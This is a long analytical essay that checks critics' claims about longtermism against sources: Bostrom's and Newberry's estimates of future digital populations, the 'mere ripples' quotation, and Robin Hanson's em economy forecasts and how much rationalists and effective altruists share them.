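By the stance check, the 2003 calculation estimates what people with certain values stand to lose, and is neither a forecast nor a plan. But Bostrom is not neutral about those values. He calls the unused starlight a waste and writes that utilitarians "are not the only ones who should strongly oppose" it. In 2014 he says we should accept digital minds in the count. He imagines the happiness of each life as a single teardrop of joy, and says it is really important to make sure "these truly are tears of joy". He plainly thinks such a future could be very good, although he doesn't say anyone must build it out of digital people.

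### Where the Milky Way figure comes from

In 2023 Torres told Kelly Hayes, who hosts a podcast for the news site Truthout, that the Milky Way alone could hold "10 to the 54" digital people, "a one followed by 45 zeros". The second number is a billion times smaller than the first. Bostrom's calculations cover a supercluster and the whole accessible universe, not the Milky Way alone.

The figure of 10^45 future lives almost certainly comes from Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a technical report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Newberry assumed that a digital person would use about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that digital people would get one per cent of the Sun's power, or about 10^24 watts. That would support roughly 10^23 people. With 10^11 stars, the Milky Way could support 10^34 people at once, and over 10^11 centuries there would be 10^45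 lives.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) repeats this figure from Newberry, so Torres may have read it in either place. The 45 zeros are therefore correct, and "10 to the 54" is the mistake. Newberry's report does give 10^54, but as the total for all the galaxies we could affect. Truthout describes the text as a rush transcript, so the mistake may not be Torres's.

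Newberry's number is rough. The report's text gives the expected life of a galactic civilisation as around 2.5 trillion years, or 25 billion centuries, which would make the total about a quarter of the 10^45 in the table. Newberry warns that the report is a working draft and probably contains errors.

The gap between Newberry and Bostrom is much larger. For roughly the same region, Newberry gets 10^54 digital lives and Bostrom 10^58, mostly because they make different assumptions about technology. Bostrom's inputs imply that an emulated person would run on a few thousandths of a watt, while Newberry allows each one as much power as a living brain uses. Torres accurately reports that longtermists regard 10^58 as conservative, but it is ten thousand times Newberry's later estimate, which also aims to be conservative.

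Newberry also points out that Bostrom's figures "concern how many people could exist", not how many we should expect. Finding the expected number requires multiplying each possible population by its probability. Torres leaves out the probability in the example they gave both interviewers, telling Hayes that helping one per cent of 10^58 people would outweigh lifting today's 1.3 billion poorest people out of poverty.

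Correcting this would not help the longtermist much. If the chance of so large a future were one in 10^30, one per cent of the expected population would still be 10^26 people. Torres could fairly reply that the comparison is flawed because even such a small probability does not change its result.

The correction does show how little longtermism depends on digital people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper starts from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts on Earth for another billion years, with ten billion lives per century. That gives an expected 10^14 future people, all of whom could be biological. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way raises the expected number to 10^32. Someone who is certain that no computer could be conscious can therefore accept the argument.

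But Greaves and MacAskill do include digital people when they think such people are possible. In a footnote, they define "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Torres complains that readers mistake warnings about human extinction for a promise to preserve *Homo sapiens*, and Greaves and MacAskill's paper, a leading longtermist work, uses "human" in the way Torres describes.

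### Is fitting in more people "the whole reason"?

Torres told Menhard that Bostrom's "whole reason" for simulating people is that more of them would fit. Torres is paraphrasing, so comparing the wording with Bostrom's is of little use in judging the claim. Its accuracy depends on whether Bostrom gives this reason and whether he gives any others.

Bostrom does value the efficiency of digital life. Greaves and MacAskill cite his 2003 paper for the point that digital beings could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently than biological ones. Torres is also right about what a total utilitarian would conclude from Bostrom's numbers.

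But Bostrom also gives reasons that don't depend on how many people there will be. In the 2008 emulation roadmap, he and Anders Sandberg say that emulation would help scientists understand the brain and let people keep back-up copies of themselves, which they might want in order to survive. In *Astronomical Waste* itself, he finds advanced technology attractive partly because people alive now might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds.

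*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, considers how well digital minds could live as well as how many could exist. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and note that enhanced or uploaded humans might be able to acquire some of the relevant traits. If one such being could get as much well-being from a computer as a thousand ordinary digital people, a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer the thousand. So "the whole reason" is too strong as an account of either Bostrom's motives or utilitarianism.

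### The "mere ripples" quotation

The sentence critics quote most often against Bostrom comes from his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, published a year before *Astronomical Waste*. At the Truthdig event, Torres quoted him as saying that the worst disasters of the twentieth century are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which matches the original. The version in Menhard's interview omits "the surface of", but the meaning is the same.

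The context changes the sentence's meaning more. Bostrom was explaining why people are badly prepared for threats to the whole species. We learned to cope with wars, earthquakes and epidemics by trial and error, because they have happened many times, but nobody can learn from an extinction. In the sentence, he first calls these events tragic for "the people immediately affected", then takes the perspective of humankind as a whole. He explains the metaphor in the next sentence, saying that the disasters have not greatly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

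Torres acknowledged this part of Bostrom's view, telling Menhard that such events are "terrible in absolute terms". But Torres explained the ripples by comparing the number of dead with the number of people who could exist in the future, and Bostrom doesn't give that reason in the passage. Gebru went further at the Truthdig event and said that longtermists explicitly call some of these tragedies "just a blip" and less bad than failing to reach utopia, but Bostrom doesn't say that in the passage either.

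A reader can still find the sentence callous or wrong. The Second World War killed about three per cent of the people then alive, which is hard to call a ripple even from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Bostrom made a similar judgement in a later essay, *The Future of Humanity*, where he describes the destruction of global civilisation, followed by the survivors' recovery, as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres is right that Bostrom repeatedly ranks disasters by whether humanity recovers from them, which places the death of millions far below extinction.

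### When funders accept the condition

An argument that begins "if you are a utilitarian" can still influence where money goes if the donors are utilitarians or close to it. Torres made this case in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), which discusses Skype founder Jaan Tallinn's view that climate change won't be an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. Torres agrees that runaway warming is unlikely, but points to the heatwaves, famines and mass migrations that scientists expect without it. A donor who gives only to prevent existential risks, as Bostrom defines them, could accept these predictions and still fund other causes.

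Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. If $100 could instead reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, then with 10^14 expected future lives it would save 100 lives on average, or 4,000 times as many. Nobody knows whether $100 can buy such a reduction, but a donor who believes it can has a reason to stop buying bednets. Greaves and MacAskill want their argument to change decisions like this one, and say that much of what society prioritises would change if people adopted it.

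Bostrom made similar calculations in 2013, estimating that Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. As Brennan notes, Torres's case that the ideology is dangerous rests largely on thought experiments and on arguments like this one about tiny reductions in risk. The argument works without counting digital people, but counting them would make a donor's case for ignoring present suffering even stronger.

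Torres also fears violence. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, they say that longtermism could justify a wide range of extreme actions "if taken literally". They told Menhard that a believer who thought utopia was near and saw other people standing in the way might decide to kill them. Torres based this on the history of other utopian movements and did not cite a longtermist who had done it. Almost any atrocity looks small beside 10^58 lives, but to justify one this way, a person would also have to believe that it made those lives more likely.

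Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) also supports the critics. In it, a blissful posthuman writes to a present-day human, urging the reader to defeat ageing, expand the mind and raise the level of happiness, and promising that people will in time find ways to move their minds to more durable media. The letter is fiction, but Bostrom wrote it to make posthuman life attractive, and its case does not depend on utilitarianism. It is better evidence than any population figure that he would welcome a future in which people become digital. However, it describes a better life for its recipient, not the largest possible population.

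It is harder to say how many people share this vision. Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that Toby Ord, Greaves, MacAskill and other recent longtermists avoid the same problems. *Remarks about longtermism*, another reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Torres confuses longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism. But its author has some sympathy with Torres, because some early and well-known longtermists arguably emphasized that utopianism too much.

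The large numbers still appear in newer work. Greaves and MacAskill include the 10^45 figure in their table, and the *Supplementary Materials* for MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* include Newberry's report. One commenter on the LessWrong reprint of Bostrom's calculation insisted that 10^58 lives "is not a rhetorical flourish". Another was uneasy about putting any number on the value of digital beings, who might be almost immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger feelings than ours. Bostrom's estimate has certainly influenced longtermists, but a longtermist can cite it without wanting the universe it describes.

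*Superintelligence*, the source of critics' 10^58 figure, also warns about what digital people could face. According to *Superintelligence 18*, another of the reading group's summaries, Bostrom describes a future that no single power controls, in which biological humans might be poor and AI minds might live much like slaves, perhaps because someone had selected them for liking it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), compares this future to Hanson's em economy, with up to trillions of agents, probably digital, in "brutal Malthusian competition". In the worst case Bostrom considers, which he regards as a catastrophe, the competition produces technological marvels but no conscious beings to enjoy them. He calls this "a Disneyland without children".

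## What Hanson wrote about emulations, and whether he recommends them

In *If Uploads Come First*, published twenty years before *Superintelligence*, Hanson (1994) described an economy in which copied minds compete for work. The essay appeared in Extropy, the extropians' magazine, and he thanked Max More and the Extropians mailing list, which connects him to one movement in the TESCREAL bundle. He also gave advice in the essay, so it is early evidence of whether he wants such an economy.

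### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson supposed that scientists would learn to model small parts of the brain before anyone could write software as intelligent as a person. They could then move a mind onto a computer without understanding how it thinks, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She accepts if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, perhaps even if it has to start out in debt for its computer.

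If a few lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, the wage falls to about the lowest any of them will accept, and a large share of the lawyers still working are copies of one woman. Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay, and he expected their copies to soon dominate the population.

Hanson acknowledged that thieves who stole one copy of an emulation could torture millions of duplicates into slave labour. He also wrote that somebody might use drugs or torture to make people's values change faster, but added, "I do not advocate such experiments".

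But Hanson did want people to accept uploading. He argued that wages would fall but total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares or land could gain more than they lost. If voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them. In a footnote he conceded that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. He thought a ban would only postpone the change while computers kept getting cheaper, making it more sudden and even more favourable to the earliest uploads. He therefore suggested that researchers "consider helping to speed the development of upload technology".

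Hanson endorsed allowing uploading, and hastening it, on the ground that almost everyone could be better off. He did not argue that a universe with more digital people is better. His opening remark that the scenario "excites me" is weaker evidence than it looks, because he explains that this part of the future seems clear to him while most of it seems foggy.

### The world of *The Age of Em*

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within about a century and that their era will last a year or two before something stranger follows. In his scenario, competition leaves most of the work to copies of the thousand or so people best suited to it, whom he compares to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. All the copies of one person form a clan, which is legally responsible for what its members do and so has a reason to keep them honest.

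According to the chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, almost all wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities, or about $8 an hour if those cost $2. Ems might work twelve hours of each day they experience, mostly in virtual offices. They need not feel hunger, illness or pain, and their surroundings can be luxurious because scenery costs almost nothing to simulate.

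Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, at speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Hanson guesses that the typical em would think a thousand times as fast as we do. To such an em, a month feels like more than eighty years and a two-year era feels like two thousand. Its robot body, if it has one, is about two millimetres tall, because smaller limbs can keep up with faster thoughts. Ems who become too inflexible to compete can retire at a slower speed, which costs one per cent as much at one per cent of their working speed.

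At any one time, most ems are "spurs", copies that do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson described a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for twenty years. In fact, a thousand copies set out each day, each did a two-hour job, and one of them carried on to the next day. Together they did 2,000 hours of plumbing for each day of leisure the plumber remembers. Hanson predicts that spurs will think of their end as forgetting an afternoon, as a drinker might forget a party, rather than as death. He expects this attitude because it helps ems get along in a competitive world, "not because it's philosophically correct".

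In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the interviewer Andy Fitch asked Hanson whom companies would copy first. Hanson answered that they would start with professionals such as software engineers and lawyers, but would soon want younger people who could adapt to the new world. Early scans would probably destroy the original brain, so companies would end up asking parents for permission to scan promising children destructively. Hanson said this had "great potential for ethical conflict" and did not say whether the parents should agree.

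Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He also extrapolates from history. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era, so growth sped up 250-fold and then about 67-fold. On these rounded figures, another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range is a week to a month. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and points out on Econlib that something as simple as zoning could prevent it.

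In Hanson's scenario, biological humans lose their jobs all at once. But they begin the era owning everything, and he expects most of them to retire comfortably, far from the hot, crowded em cities. A reader of Overcoming Bias remarked that even $100 invested at the start could grow enormously. If the economy doubled every month for two years and the investment kept pace, the $100 would become about $1.7 billion. In his talk, Hanson said that people who own little besides their ability to work will "be out of money and starve" unless they arrange insurance or a share of other people's wealth beforehand. He recommends doing so, and guesses that only some places will.

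### What will be and what should be

Hanson writes in the book's *Introduction*, "I mainly try to foresee what will be, rather than what should be", and adds that he hopes policy insight will follow. In the talk, he said he was describing the likely result "if we did the least to avoid it", and told the audience, "If you don't like it, change it." The forecast is therefore conditional. It assumes competitive markets and little regulation, and Hanson puts the odds that it is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

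Hanson does evaluate the em world near the end of the book, in the chapter *Choices*. He opens it by asking whether this is "a good or a bad scenario". He says the answer depends on the criteria, and starts with those that most people seem to use. When researchers asked people to judge possible futures for 2050, the respondents cared mostly about whether future people would be honest, warm and caring, and much less about poverty, freedom or disease.

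According to the summary for *The Age of Em*, the em world does well by these criteria. It also does well by the utilitarian criterion of how many creatures find their lives worth living, since there would be a great many ems and productive people tend to be happier. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked why so many rich people are "so horrified by a vast future of poor folk". A reply in the comments gives the reasoning behind the question, that poor people would be better off rich but are on average no worse off than if they had never existed.

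Ems would be glad to exist partly because employers would select for contentment. Suppose a company scans a thousand people, and only ten are content to work long hours for subsistence pay. If it makes a million copies of each of the ten and none of the others, it gets ten million contented workers without improving anyone's life. A utilitarian can still count their contentment as a good, but that does not answer someone who thinks a good life takes more than contentment.

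The book also recommends policies, including faster research on models of brain cells. If these models were the last part of the technology to be completed, the change could arrive without warning, so early progress on them would give people time to prepare. Early progress would also remove an obstacle to emulation, so nobody who wanted to prevent an em economy would take this advice.

When an audience member at his talk asked how to promote or stop the em era, Hanson said that supporters could work on the technology or try to smooth the transition. He said opponents would have to create a strong world government that could inspect everybody's computers, which he called "possible, but dangerous". He doubted that such a government would come in time.

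Fitch ended their interview by asking Hanson to make a persuasive case for welcoming the em future. Hanson declined, saying that a traveller can't expect people to love a foreign country more than their own, and that he hoped only to make the em future seem less bad than they had thought. Earlier he had given advice about how to do well in a world that was coming anyway. He said that if he was willing to count ems among his descendants, he would want his children to try to become ems, as a farmer two centuries ago might have sent his children to the city.

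He is just as cautious in *On Disowning Descendants*, an Overcoming Bias post that *Superintelligence 18* reprints at length. He compares readers who reject the em era to parents thinking of disowning a child, and asks them to study the child's life carefully first. If they still want to disown it, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong". He also grants that people who fight to prevent the em era may be acting on their core values.

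### Five out of ten, or 4.9 without humans

Hanson came closest to a personal verdict in June 2016, when Caplan asked him on Econlib (2016) to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year.

Hanson took Caplan to be asking about the value of the whole future, so he replaced the first item with a future in which no ems or other AI ever appear. In his answers, which Econlib published the next day, he gave that future a 2. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 to the same outcome if biological humans went extinct a year later.

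On this scale, human extinction lowers the score by 0.1 points, and never having AI lowers it by 3. Hanson therefore ranks a future in which humans die out almost immediately and ems survive far above one in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally. Caplan was appalled that Hanson was "treating imminent human extinction as a minor cost of progress". Hanson replied, correctly, that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm if the future as a whole is hugely valuable, but this doesn't change his ranking.

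He also told Caplan that such horror makes sense only to people who think a creature must be made of the right kind of atoms to be conscious or to matter morally. But someone can believe that ems are fully conscious and still be horrified, because billions of people would die.

If Gebru and Torres wanted to show that a prominent futurist could accept the loss of biological humanity, Hanson's ratings would be much better evidence than his wage forecast. But the ratings rank survival above extinction, and Hanson does not propose that anybody cause extinction. Part of the 5 also comes from whatever follows the em era, so it is not a score for life on a subsistence wage. He began his answer by saying that he presents himself in the book as "an expert on facts, not on values".

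| Subject | Hanson's forecast | His evaluation or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Em wages | Close to the cost of running an em | A drawback, but the usual condition in history |
| Em lives | Long hours in comfortable virtual surroundings | Most ems find life worth living, which counts in the scenario's favour |
| Short-lived copies | Most ems at any one time | Ems will accept them; he does not say whether they are right |
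| Biological humans | Owners grow rich, and people without assets may starve | Arrange insurance or sharing beforehand |
| Human extinction within a year | Possible, but he does not predict it | Lowers the value of the future from 5 to 4.9 |
| The arrival of ems | Within roughly a century | Speed up cell modelling |

### The missing humans

Caplan thinks Hanson's values show in what he left out of *The Age of Em*. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan estimates that about 2% of the book concerns the lives of biological humans, and argues that an author with no view on whether ems are conscious would have given biological humans about half. Hanson answered in their exchange that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era", so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. Caplan found this bizarre, since by Hanson's own account humans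 become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of politics and religion.

A year or two is too short to settle some of these questions, since a child born when the era began would barely be talking when it ended. But the end of paid work would be among the largest events in the lives of most people then alive, and "very little happens" is a strange way to describe it. Caplan's explanation is that Hanson finds biological humans unworthy of interest once trillions of ems exist. The 4.9 figure fits that explanation well, although a book about ems would mostly be about ems whatever its author thought of humans.

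Caplan also accuses Hanson of slipping into advocacy. Hanson writes in the book that near-subsistence wages may scare readers, but that it is "worth remembering" that almost all animals and most humans have lived on them. When Caplan objected that no parent would find this comforting, Hanson replied, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Hanson does tend to follow a frightening detail with a reassuring comparison, and readers can easily take this for a recommendation. But in the talk where he listed ems' beautiful bodies and freedom from disease, he also listed subsistence wages, more inequality and less democracy.

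They also disagreed about how safe humans would be. Hanson hopes that ems would leave humans alone, just as we don't rob retired people, because everyone relies on the same laws and property rights. Caplan replied that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance in one human year would be around 40%. This figure requires about a hundred em generations in a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty generations and a chance of about 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson answered that a "reasonable hope" is not the same as telling readers not to worry, and that he could offer few guarantees.

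The favourable verdict on em lives depends on how employers would treat ems. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't use pain to motivate them, as Stalin used the fear of execution to motivate his nuclear scientists. Hanson thinks threats work badly on people who must be creative or take the initiative, and says nobody motivates today's most productive workers with torture. Caplan answers that those workers are free to quit. Hanson had been careful to say only that he saw no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, not that they wouldn't be. If Caplan is right about pain, many ems might not find their lives worth living, and the em world could fail Hanson's utilitarian test.

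Caplan ends his long critique on Econlib by writing, "I hope the Age of Em comes". He expects companies to copy docile workers who would pose no threat to their rich human owners, and he doubts that simulated people would be conscious. He endorses an em economy more openly than Hanson does, because he thinks it would benefit biological humans.

The sociologist Steve Fuller read the book as a work of transhumanism. In a review that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Fuller credits him with the "most substantive contributions to the contemporary definition of transhumanism" of any economist. Hanson wasn't sure he deserved the label but appreciated the thought. The praise places him firmly in the transhumanist tradition but doesn't show that he wants ems to replace people. Fuller thinks the central moral issue is how humans and uploads could live together peacefully and equitably, and Hanson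 called his account fair.

Fuller worried that ems might come to neglect humans as humans neglect other primates. Hanson agreed that, with enough change, ems could see humans more as humans see animals, but he thought that whatever followed the em era was the greater danger.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson's scenario depends on brain emulation arriving before human-level AI. In his talk, he said experienced AI researchers thought their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, a pace that implied two to four centuries in all. AI has since advanced far faster. In 2023, Hanson extended his argument about descendants to minds not copied from brains.

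In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behaviour. For humans, he says, most of these are now in culture rather than DNA. He argues that we are giving AIs our tendencies to value things like love, music, law and liberty, and that AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He therefore calls AIs "literally our descendants". Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, he concludes that fighting AIs because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

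He compares this to a ban on leaving Earth. Somebody might argue that nobody should settle space, because the settlers will one day outnumber the people on Earth and perhaps kill them. Hanson thinks this argument makes no sense before anyone has left, because the settlers would be our descendants as much as the people who stayed. He allows that it might make sense to take your own side once both groups exist.

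The argument is weakest where it moves from evolution to what people ought to do. We don't have to value what natural selection favours, and Hanson wrote in the introduction to *The Age of Em* that adaptive behaviour is not guaranteed to be good for the world. AIs also may not inherit the values he lists, in which case they would be our descendants only in the sense that we had made them. Even if we loved them as our children, we could reasonably object to being killed by them.

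Hanson answers that last worry mainly with factual claims. In 2023 he thought AIs were a long way from being able to kill everyone, or wanting to, so he opposed calls to halt AI until researchers can align it, which he described as keeping AIs "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". In *AI Is Like Our Descendants*, Hanson (2024) described rivalry and nurture as the two ways we could relate to a machine more capable than ourselves.

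This brings him closer to what the critics describe than *The Age of Em* did. In the essay, he tells readers who want to fight their AI descendants that they are making a mistake, whereas in the book he could not say that readers who disowned their em descendants were wrong. He also looks forward to the "even more spectacular kinds of minds" that AIs will create. His position resembles Larry Page's view of digital life as the next step in evolution, and it does not depend on copied workers or low wages. But Hanson does not say that humans should make way for AIs, and he wrote the essay against people who warn about AI, including Yudkowsky.

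Hanson has also appeared in the "Worthy Successor" series on Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. According to the episode's description, he warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that, unless it changes course, a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. The successor in this warning need not be digital.

### Hanson's stance in one paragraph

Hanson forecasts that if people learn to emulate brains before they build human-level AI, and do little to restrict copying, emulations ("ems") will do almost all the work for near-subsistence wages. In this forecast, biological humans lose their jobs, those with assets grow rich, and those without assets or help may starve. He thinks most ems would find their lives worth living, and he rates a future with an em era well above one in which humans never develop AI, even if biological humans die out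 soon after that era begins. He considers their extinction a great harm, though a small fraction of what is at stake. He advises people to accept emulation, prepare for it and speed up some of the research behind it, but he does not call for replacing humanity, and he declines to say that people who reject the em world are wrong. Since 2023 he has also argued that people should treat AIs as descendants and should not halt AI development until alignment is solved.

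## Whether Hanson speaks for rationalists and effective altruists

Hanson's view of an em economy is evidence of what other people think only if they agree with him. Rationalists and effective altruists never chose him as their spokesman, so a critic who treats him as one has to establish the connection some other way. Gebru, Torres and their allies sometimes name him, usually to show that he holds offensive social opinions or helped inspire the movement, but they rarely mention emulation when they do.

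### Where critics name Hanson

In *Understanding "longtermism"*, a 2022 *Salon* article, Torres introduced Hanson as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, a "men's rights" advocate and a transhumanist since the 1990s. Torres then discussed his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In it, Hanson asked how survivors could rebuild industry after a collapse, and suggested keeping people in underground refuges. Because the survivors might have to start again as hunter-gatherers, he wanted some of the people in the refuges to come from groups that still live that way.

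The refuges are meant to stop biological humans from dying out, so the chapter is poor evidence that Hanson wants digital minds to replace them. Readers may well still find it insulting to treat whole peoples as an insurance policy for everyone else.

Torres names Hanson in four places in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, an early 2023 essay in Truthdig. One is a list of seven people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MacAskill, whom effective altruists revere for their intelligence. In another, Torres says he attended a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Torres also objects to Hanson's phrase "elite ethnicities", including it in a catalogue of ideas in the community that Torres considers racist or eugenic. Hanson used the phrase to mean Jewish people, who he noted are heavily represented among billionaires and prizewinners.

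The fourth place is a footnote stating that Hanson "literally once argued" that the main problem with the Holocaust was a shortage of Nazis. The passage Torres quotes is from *The Common Sense Case for Liberty*, Bryan Caplan's opening statement for a debate against Hanson. Caplan said that Hanson had recently told him this, and gave the arithmetic. If six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it, the Nazis would outbid the Jews by $5.4 trillion. Caplan wanted to show that judging outcomes by what people would pay for them leads to monstrous conclusions.

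The footnote presents a summary by Caplan, Hanson's opponent, as Hanson's own argument. Only the words "the main problem" appear in Caplan's text as a quotation from Hanson. Caplan did vouch for the substance on Econlib in 2009, where he agreed that Hanson endorses monstrous actions in strange hypothetical cases, and added that people who do so are "almost always harmless". Whatever Hanson said to Caplan was about economic efficiency and has no bearing on whether anybody wants digital people.

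In *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better* (2023), Gleiberman makes the broadest claim about Hanson's importance. She writes that effective altruism's founders came from an online subculture that "coalesced in the mid-2000s around transhumanist thinkers", and she names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, David Pearce, Hanson and Aubrey de Grey.

Those five had very different projects. De Grey wanted to cure ageing, which would keep people in their bodies. He argued that no other work could save as many lives, since more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. Yudkowsky was trying to create a safe superintelligence, and Pearce hoped to abolish suffering. A young philosopher who admired all five would not have found a single plan in their work, let alone Hanson's forecast of wages.

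Gleiberman places transhumanists in effective altruism from the start, but Torres gave Menhard a different history. In Torres's account, effective altruism goes back to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not excuse us from helping the poor. Its first organisation, Giving What We Can, began in 2009 with a focus on global poverty, and some effective altruists discovered Bostrom only afterwards. If Torres has the order right, the transhumanists influenced a movement that already existed.

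Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's joint paper lists eighteen people as figures in the seven ideologies, including Yudkowsky, Alexander and Peter Thiel under rationalism, but not Hanson. Torres didn't mention him to Menhard either, even when she asked how digital people would live. By then Torres had criticised Hanson in print and had written a paper with him, so Torres probably knew of *The Age of Em* and did not think of it as longtermist writing.

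One hostile source, RationalWiki's *Robin Hanson*, does discuss ems at length. RationalWiki is a volunteer-written website that criticises pseudoscience and, often, LessWrong. The article summarises Hanson's book and reports that he considers its future desirable, but objects that ems who must work nearly all the time to stay alive would be slaves in all but name. It also attacks posts in which Hanson compared unequal access to sex with unequal income, and infidelity with rape. But it says of the em future that he "appears to be alone in thinking this is a good future".

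When Caplan expressed horror on Econlib at how calmly Hanson treated human extinction, at least one commenter defended Hanson. The commenter argued that replacing brain cells with chips that do the same job is no worse than fitting artificial arms and legs, and doubted that humans could go extinct once brain emulations existed, since the emulations could assemble a human genome and bring people back. Still, RationalWiki's editors blamed only Hanson for the future he described, though they had every reason to blame the whole community.

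### Belonging, influence and agreement

Calling someone representative of a movement can mean that they belong to it, that they shaped it, or that its members agree with them. The founder of a village choir may still sing in it and have chosen half its repertoire, yet be the only member who wants to perform in Latin. She represents the choir in the first two senses but not the third, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that the choir wants to perform in Latin.

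Hanson belonged to the rationalist community, which formed partly around his blog. Yudkowsky wrote for that blog, Overcoming Bias, before he started LessWrong. Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview about *The Age of Em*, introduces the two men as fellow AI visionaries. Outsiders also call Hanson a rationalist. His list of interviews, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes a 2021 podcast episode about aliens titled "Rationalist Ufology".

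Hanson's connection to effective altruism is looser, and is mainly through Oxford. Torres said at the Truthdig event that the Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation. Hanson was a research associate of the institute, but his job was in Virginia, so the shared offices are better evidence about Bostrom and the staff who worked there than about him.

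Hanson also wrote *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2018) with Torres and twelve others, which is further evidence that he moved in these circles. The paper sorts possible futures into four kinds, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes course because of a radical new technology, or spreads into space. Emulation is one of the technologies that could bring about the third kind, and an em economy would be an example of it, but classifying a future this way doesn't amount to recommending it.

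Writing a paper with Hanson does not show that someone shares his opinion of ems. If it did, Torres, who also wrote one with him, would share it too. Torres can fairly answer that they were a longtermist until about 2019 and now regret it. But even a longtermist in 2018 could help Hanson classify futures without agreeing with him about ems.

There is a strong case that Hanson influenced rationalists. Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, wrote in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson had influenced his thinking "more than almost anyone else I've ever read". On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he also names Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom as thinkers who had built up a backlog of ideas, probably in journals, before the early internet brought those ideas to a wider public.

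Alexander mentions several ideas that he and other readers took from Hanson. One is signalling, the theory that people do many things mainly to show others what kind of person they are. Another is the outside view, such as predicting how long a kitchen renovation will take from how long other people's took instead of from its own schedule. Hanson also promoted prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Gleiberman counts these markets among the aims that effective altruists inherited from transhumanists, so in this case Hanson's influence reached both rationalists and effective altruists.

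None of these ideas is about emulation, and someone can bet on elections in a prediction market without taking a position on brain emulation. When Alexander calls *The Age of Em* "a manifesto", he means that Hanson assumes competitive ems will adopt the best institutions, and uses that assumption to introduce thousands of readers to prediction markets and a special kind of auction. Out of context, the word could be mistaken for proof that Hanson was campaigning for an em economy.

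### What an admirer disliked about the em world

Alexander highly recommended the book but disagreed with much of it. He illustrates the labour practices it describes with the example of an em surgeon. Her employer lets her sleep for one night and saves a copy of her rested mind. Whenever a working copy gets tired, the employer lets it finish the operation, deletes it and starts a new one from the saved copy, so the employer pays for only one night's sleep. Alexander jokes that Hanson could find solutions that would not occur to a psychopath, and RationalWiki's section on the book opens with that joke.

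Hanson argues that ems would be comfortable and content. Alexander answers that the citizens of *Brave New World* also have food, safety and jobs. He concedes that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are happy to work eighteen hours a day. But he thinks we are entitled to defend our own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary, and he suspects that Hanson does not much mind if ems lose their leisure.

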